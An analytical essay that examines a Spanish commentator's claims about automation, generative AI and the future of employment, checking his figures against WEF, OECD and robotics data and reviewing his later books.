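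In the third quarter of 2026 Spain had 22,852,600 people in work, according to INE's *Encuesta de población activa. Últimos datos*, the national statistics office's labour force survey. Unemployment was 10.18%, down from 13.8% at the end of 2019. Job growth has slowed, however. Europa Press' *El paro sube en 95.900 personas en verano* (2026) reported that the 73,600 jobs added that quarter were the fewest for a third quarter since 2019.

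Other rich countries also did well. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's employment director, wrote during the first months of the pandemic that the employment rate had reached a record 68.9% at the end of 2019 (Scarpetta, in *Rebuilding a future that works for all*). In the first quarter of 2026 it averaged 72.1% (OECD, 2026), though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. By then, OECD unemployment had been at or below 5% for more than four years. Pay has done worse, and in about a third of member countries real wages were still below their level of early 2021, just before inflation surged. Ortega and Steinberg had feared that workers would end up in worse-paid jobs, but inflation is a better explanation for this loss than robots are.

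They were partly right about automation. They wrote that annual installations of industrial and service robots had grown by "an astonishing 20%" from 2018 to 2020, which must have been partly a forecast, since 2020 was only half over. The figure was wrong for industrial robots. The IFR counted 384,000 installations in 2020, about 9% fewer than in 2018, and installations in Europe fell by 8% in 2020 alone. The surge came in 2021, when installations rose by 31% worldwide, to 517,385, and by 24% in Europe.

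Spain took longer to recover. Robot installations there peaked at more than 5,000 in 2018 and then stagnated for three years, according to Advanced Manufacturing Madrid's *Metal, among the main markets for industrial robotics* (2023). Invest in Spain's *Spain ranked fourth in EU in industrial robotics investment* reported that they rose by 12% in 2022, but only to 3,800.

So firms bought most of their new robots when orders returned, and they were hiring at the same time. This is poor evidence that a slump drives firms to replace people with machines. But industrial robots mostly work in factories, while the lockdowns hit hotels, restaurants and shops hardest. The robot counts also leave out chatbots and self-service tills. Frey may therefore have been right about customers who avoid personal contact, even if these figures don't show it.

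The recovery doesn't prove that the authors' fear was baseless either. They warned of what markets would do "in the absence of some kind of state intervention", and states intervened on an enormous scale. Furlough kept workers attached to their employers, and public spending kept up demand. The two effects would be hard to separate, but together they made a pause much less necessary.

### The 6.1 million jobs

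For the scale of the threat, Ortega and Steinberg write that the World Economic Forum had predicted a net loss of 6.1 million jobs to automation in 15 economies "between 2020 and 2021". They cite the Forum's 2016 report and its press release, which contain a different forecast:

| | Ortega and Steinberg | World Economic Forum, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Net jobs lost | 6.1 million | 5.1 million |
| Period | 2020 to 2021 | 2015 to 2020 |
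| Cause | Automation | All "disruptive labour market changes", including ageing and political instability |

The World Economic Forum's press release *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) forecasts 7.1 million jobs lost and 2.1 million created, a net loss of about 5 million. The forecast period was almost over when the authors used these figures to describe the future. The net loss was small, at less than 0.5% of the roughly 1.1 billion workers in the estimate, which left out China for lack of comparable data.

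By contrast, a newer forecast in the World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) predicted that the new division of labour between people and machines could displace 75 million jobs by 2022 but create 133 million, a net gain of 58 million. The same release estimated that 54% of employees at large companies would need substantial retraining. Ortega and Steinberg use the 54% figure, which they extend to all workers, but leave out the net gain in jobs. Neither forecast deserves much weight, since both extrapolate from what executives at a few hundred large companies expected.

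### "Digitalization as a common good"

Online retraining requires internet access, which Ortega wrote about in 2021 with María Belén Abdala of CIPPEC, an Argentine think tank, and Julia Pomares, then chief adviser to the head of the Buenos Aires city government. Their article, in *Digitalization as a common good*, does not mention the pause or automation. It describes connectivity as a former luxury that is now a necessity, like electricity or running water, and includes it in a new social contract.

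They point out that 93% of the world's people lived within reach of a mobile or broadband signal, but only 53.6% used the internet. Most people offline therefore had coverage but faced another obstacle, such as price or skills. In 19 of the least developed countries, a basic fixed broadband connection cost more than 20% of average monthly income. They also say that 4.1 billion people lacked access, but that was roughly the number online, and about 3.6 billion were offline.

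Their definition of a common good is more problematic. They credit the economist Elinor Ostrom with the idea that such a good is "non-rivalrous", meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and "non-excludable", meaning it is almost impossible to stop anyone from using it. Economists call that a public good. The shared resources Ostrom studied, such as fisheries, are depleted by use. Internet access is also easy to deny, as the authors' figures on price show, and they mention that the coup in Myanmar cut people off. The comparison with running water works better, because a government can require a supplier to serve everyone at a price they can afford.

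They also use Myanmar as an example of how competition can lower prices. After the country opened its mobile market, the price of a SIM card fell from $150 in 2013 to $1.50 in 2015. Where markets are not enough, they want public money to attract private investment. They cite an estimate that universal access in Africa by 2030 could cost $100 billion, and suggest using recovery funds, development aid and taxes on digital platforms. They put tax avoidance by these platforms at $240 billion in 2019, but that figure is the top of an OECD range for all multinationals, so taxing the platforms alone would yield far less.

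The authors want basic digital education for all citizens and advanced training for specialists, with retraining programmes alongside new networks. They also propose a global charter of digital rights to protect the most vulnerable. These measures support an inclusive recovery by filling a gap in the pause proposal, which would have helped people with jobs keep them but offered less to people who could not get online to study or look for work.

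## Generative AI and the idea of employment, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months governments were worrying about how generative AI, which produces text, code and images, would affect jobs. In the 2020 pause proposal, Ortega had treated employment as something to protect until a recession ended. But in his Agenda Pública column of 1 June 2023, *AI: From Employment to Jobs*, he wrote that the idea of employment "may be reduced or even disappear".

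### Employment and work

The title is confusing in English, where "employment" and "jobs" mean nearly the same thing. Spanish separates *empleo*, a salaried position, from *trabajo*, work of any kind. The plural *trabajos* can mean separate pieces of work, which seems to be the sense here. Ortega expects one person to do many "jobs" for different people or companies, and says that not everyone will have them. He adds that "tasks" would be a better word.

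A bank clerk in this future might check loan files for two banks on Monday and Tuesday, correct a chatbot's answers for an insurer on Wednesday, and have no work on Thursday. The clerk would still work, but no company would owe them a salary, paid holidays or notice of dismissal.

The legal philosopher Rey Pérez (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y transformaciones en la concepción tradicional del trabajo*, defines employment as labour in exchange for a wage, and work as any activity that connects a person with others and earns social recognition. Looking after an elderly parent is work but not employment. Rey Pérez points out that schools prepare children for employment, that pensions depend on years of contributions, and that people introduce themselves by their occupation. A society could therefore have plenty of work left and still be in trouble if employment shrank.

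Ortega argues that employment is a recent institution, which grew with industry and commerce after slavery, serfdom and the guilds. Paid labour is much older, and ancient Athens paid free men to build its temples. But stable jobs with a contract, sick pay and a pension are mostly a product of the last 150 years, and unions and legislators did as much as factories to create them. Muñoz de Bustillo Llorente (2023), in *Cambio técnico, empleo y desigualdad. Notas para un debate abierto*, similarly points out that societies have in the past built mechanisms to prevent the harms of technical change. If so, the survival of employment won't depend on technology alone.

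Ortega also asks whether the world is moving towards fewer jobs, "as Keynes foresaw a century ago". In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", however, Keynes predicted fewer hours. He imagined a fifteen-hour week, with the remaining work shared as widely as possible, and called technological unemployment a temporary phase. In Ortega's version, some people have several pieces of work and others have none, which is a much worse outcome.

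### Why office work, and why coding

Earlier computers mostly helped educated workers. Primicias' *¿Acabará la IA generativa con la clase media?* explains that computers found and organised information faster, which left these workers more time to interpret it, while software and robots took over the repetitive tasks that had given many middle-class people a living. Generative AI can also do some of the interpreting. A conventional program follows rules written in advance, so it can't handle an unusual letter from a customer, but a language model trained on vast amounts of text can draft a sensible reply.

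Ortega takes this point from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023*, in which employers expected less displacement of manual work than before and more automation of reasoning, communication and coordination. He adds that these abilities are "very middle class", which is fair, since they make up most of what managers, administrators and many professionals do. He leaves out that the same employers had lowered their overall expectations of automation. In 2020 they expected machines to do 47% of business tasks by 2025, but in 2023 they expected 42% by 2027.

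Ortega's example of a skill that may lose its value is coding, because it "is becoming more automated". This is a change from 2019, when he advised young people to study technology and engineering. The best evidence came two years after his remark, when Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found in the records of a large American payroll company that, by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. There was no such fall among older developers. Junior developers write code to someone else's specification, which AI does well, while experienced ones also decide what to build and notice when it's wrong. Ortega was probably right about coding as a way into a career, but less so about software expertise in general.

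### The Forum's forecasts change sign

Ortega's main figures for the future come from the same 2023 report. The Forum's next forecast, in January 2025, pointed the other way:

| | 2023 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023 to 2027 | 2025 to 2030 |
| Jobs created | 69 million | 170 million |
| Jobs cut | 83 million | 92 million |
| Net change | 14 million fewer | 78 million more |
| Jobs covered | 673 million | about 1.2 billion |
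| Net change as a share | −2% | +7% |

Ortega copied the 2023 numbers correctly. He also writes that 23% of all jobs will "change", but that figure is the sum of the jobs created and the jobs cut, divided by 673 million. It does not measure how many existing jobs will have different content.

More seriously, he offers the net loss as proof that the impact of AI and automation "is not mere speculation about the future". But the employers expected technology to add jobs on balance, as *Como la tecnologia sigue transformando las profesiones* notes, and attributed the losses mainly to slow growth, shortages and the rising cost of living. Half of the organisations expected AI to lead to more jobs and a quarter expected fewer, according to the summary in *Ambitos de afectacion IA en el mercado de trabajo* (2023).

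The 2025 forecast is equally weak evidence against him. It covers almost twice as many jobs as the 2023 one, and the occupation with the largest expected growth is farm work, which has little to do with the middle classes of Madrid or Ohio. The Forum expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and eliminate 9 million, a negligible net gain in a total of 1.2 billion. Both forecasts rest on a survey of employers, and the result moved from a net loss of 14 million jobs to a net gain of 78 million within two years, which suggests that it mostly reflects how employers feel about the economy.

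### Robots in Britain and new work in America

Ortega says "it is already happening" and cites a British study by Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente. By his account, robots displaced 32,328 workers between 1993 and 2015, and trade with China displaced 21,109. Each additional robot per thousand workers lowered employment by 0.5 percentage points, or about five people per robot.

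That is a large effect for each robot, but Britain bought few of them. Its manufacturers shed well over a million jobs in those years, so robots account for roughly 3% of the fall at most, and China for less. Even if the comparison between the two is correct, nearly all of the decline remains unexplained. The study is also about industrial robots, so it can't show that software is replacing people who reason and coordinate.

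The work of David Autor, an economist at MIT, suits Ortega's argument better. Autor and three colleagues compared US census lists of job titles from 1940 onwards and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations, counting a patent as automation if it resembled the workers' tasks and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces. New job titles appeared mainly where augmentation was strong, and demand for labour fell where automation was strong.

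Until about 1980, much of the new work was in mid-paid factory and office occupations. Since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, badly paid services. Ortega reports this accurately and connects it to the hollowing out of the middle classes and to Trump's election, as he had before. But the 60% figure is hard to reconcile with a column about the end of employment, because it means that for eighty years the economy kept creating jobs to replace the ones it lost. Autor himself argued in 2024 that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting people with less training do work that now requires a doctor or a lawyer. Ramos (2024) writes in *Intel·ligència artificial i ocupació. Què en sabem fins ara?* that the outcome depends on how far a technology complements workers.

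### Hours, ageing and a wrong number

Ortega observes that employment in Spain had grown faster than hours worked, and he reads this as a sharing out of work "to the detriment of productivity". But if a firm takes the 4,000 hours worked by 100 people and spreads them over 110, output per person falls by 9% while output per hour, the usual measure of productivity, stays the same. Shorter hours can also come from more sick leave or from people choosing part-time work. His other figure, a fall in hours across the OECD between 2018 and 2021, ends in the middle of the pandemic.

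His argument about ageing is better supported. He cites a finding by the BBVA Foundation and the Valencian research institute Ivie that human capital per person in Spain has fallen by 19% since the start of the century. Economists usually value human capital by people's future earnings, so an older population has less human capital even if it is better educated. Ortega expects firms to respond by investing in machines, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found that ageing countries do adopt more robots.

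A firm that automates because it can't find staff isn't putting anyone out of work. Economistas sin Fronteras (2023) criticise forecasts for overlooking how many workers will be available, and conclude that the final balance is hard to determine. Ageing therefore strengthens Ortega's case for automation, but it also weakens his argument that automation will cause unemployment.

He adds that ageing might solve Spain's youth unemployment, which he gives as 12.8%, "double the EU average". But 12.8% was Spain's unemployment rate for all ages in the spring of 2023. Its youth rate was close to 30%, and the EU's was about 14%.

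### Is employment giving way to tasks?

If Ortega were right about where work is heading, more people should be working for themselves or for several clients. He says that self-employment has been growing across the OECD, "albeit with ups and downs". But its share of employment in Spain has fallen from about 18% in 2008 to about 15% in recent years, and it has also fallen in the EU as a whole. Only around 4% of employed people in the EU have a second job.

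Spanish employment has even become more stable, judging by contract type. A labour reform that took full effect in 2022 restricted temporary contracts, and the share of employees with one fell from about 25% to about 16%. Some of the new permanent contracts are seasonal, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. The law reversed the trend Ortega describes at Glovo, a delivery platform whose couriers were the best-known example of people paid by the task. After years of fines and court cases, Glovo began hiring its Spanish couriers as employees in 2025.

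Task work is more common at the bottom of the AI industry. Ortega mentions the badly paid people who prepare its data. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. He is right that such work adds to inequality, though the people who do it are a small part of the world's labour force.

The clearest sign of trouble for middle-class jobs is the fall in employment among young developers in the Stanford data. Employment can fall without layoffs. For example, if ten of a firm's 100 analysts leave each year and it doesn't replace them, it has 70 after three years. Rules that protect existing jobs, including a pause like the one Ortega proposed in 2020, would not help the 30 graduates who might have been hired to replace those who left.

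The fall fits Ortega's fear for the middle classes better than his fear for employment, since total US employment kept growing over the same period. AI is only one possible cause. The fall began just as ChatGPT appeared, too early for most firms to have reorganised around it, and interest rates had already been rising for months. AI may explain more of what happened later.

In Spain the signs are fainter. El Plural's *Javier Cañizares, CEO de Hirint* (2026) reports a 5% fall in job offers in computing and telecommunications and links it to AI's effect on junior staff. But the figure covers the whole sector, so it doesn't show whether the lost jobs would have gone to young workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed individual workers in Denmark through official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours up to 2024.

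AI could also make jobs worse even if it doesn't destroy them on a large scale, according to the columnist Parmy Olson, whose warning García Villarejo (2026) reports in *La crisis laboral por la IA de la que nadie habla*. Ortega hardly considers this possibility, and it would not show up in employment statistics.

### The case for slow change

The Spanish innovation professor Enrique Dans expects offices, bosses and endless email to survive the next ten years. Dans (2025) argues in *Cuando el futuro del trabajo se repite* that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Firms were adopting AI unevenly, productivity had barely moved, and most people used AI to write summaries and emails. He adds that AI needs so much human supervision that it creates as much work as it destroys, but cites no study for this.

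Dans had recently believed the opposite. In *La aritmética del trabajo*, published in August 2023, two months after Ortega's column, Dans (2023) called it certain that technology would cause unemployment, because it lets firms do more with less. In the later article, Dans doesn't explain what was wrong with this reasoning. It leaves out demand, since a firm that can do more with less may also sell more.

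Dans's description of how people used AI also became outdated quickly. Coding agents now carry out whole programming tasks, and adoption is speeding up. According to Eurostat, the share of EU firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. That figure includes firms that use only one AI tool, so Dans could reply that adoption is still shallow.

Ortega's column contains a partial answer to Dans. Ortega admits that his prediction "may seem audacious" when employment is growing and employers can't find staff. The OECD (2023) confirmed soon afterwards that employment had held up even as the recovery lost momentum. Ortega nevertheless calls the end of employment "possible, even probable" and argues that societies should start planning for it while things still look good. He gives no date, so ten more years of ordinary office life would not prove him wrong, and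 his prediction gives governments little help in deciding how fast to act. Their views are closer than they seem, because Dans expects AI to make work "more fragmented, more distributed". They differ mainly on whether today's institutions can absorb the change.

### Who pays for the welfare state?

Ortega ends the column by asking who will pay the taxes that maintain "a certain welfare state" and public investment. He wonders whether it will be machines and programs, and so ultimately capital. He proposes no tax, although in 2018 he and his co-authors favoured taxing rents.

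The problem is serious because Spain, like most of Europe, raises more than half of its tax revenue from social contributions and personal income tax, and less than a tenth from corporate tax. If a bank replaces a clerk who costs 40,000 euros a year with software that costs 10,000, its annual profit rises by 30,000. The state loses the 16,000 it received in contributions and income tax from the clerk's job and collects 7,500 in corporate tax at a rate of 25%, which leaves it 8,500 worse off before it pays any unemployment benefit. To recover the full 16,000 from the bank, it would have to tax the extra profit at 53%.

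If the clerk finds a similar job elsewhere, the state loses nothing and gains the 7,500. There is a shortfall only when total employment falls or the new jobs pay less. That has not happened in Spain, where more people are in work than before the pandemic.

The shift from employment to task work would reduce social contributions even if nobody were out of work. In Spain, an employee on 30,000 euros a year and the employer together pay about 11,000 in contributions. A self-employed person with the same net income could pay as little as about 5,000 in 2025, in return for a smaller pension. Ortega doesn't make this connection, but it is the best reason to take his question seriously without believing in mass unemployment. Governments could partly close the gap by charging both groups the same, without taxing machines.

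Rey Pérez suggests exploring a basic income, taxes on automation, and shorter hours with the work shared among more people. Sharing work would revive something like the future Keynes predicted. But it would protect the tax base only if hourly pay rose enough to keep total wages up, and for that, workers would need a share of the savings from automation.

### The later books

Ortega published two books in 2025, neither of them a study of the labour market. The essay *Soledad sin solitud*, which won the Jovellanos prize, distinguishes unwanted loneliness from the solitude people seek in order to think. In *El olvidado arte de estar a solas*, a review of the essay, Alonso (2026) lists insecurity and mobility among the causes of modern loneliness. According to Alonso, Ortega also describes Japanese robots that offer attention and affection, and worries about how such company affects people, but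 does not decide whether it can replace a human being. Rey Pérez, by contrast, thinks care must remain human work.

The novel *Sé agua* (Ortega, 2025) deals with jobs more directly. In the opening chapters, the narrator waits tables in a future Madrid after losing a high-tech job through a superior's mistake. His father had already lost his job to AI. Robots scrub the square and an earpiece translates the customers' orders, but a person still serves the food. When two customers collapse, a driverless flying ambulance brings two human paramedics to treat them.

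In Ortega's columns, people who lose out to technology vote for populists. In the novel, voters have already elected leaders who roll back rights and freedoms, and the social crisis caused by the mass arrival of AI removes those leaders from power one after another. A novel isn't a forecast, but this one shows that Ortega could imagine the anger bringing leaders down as well as electing them.

He still writes for Agenda Pública (2026), where he argued in a column of 18 September that banning social media for minors could push them into less regulated spaces and force adults to prove their age. The June 2023 column remains the main evidence of his later view on work.
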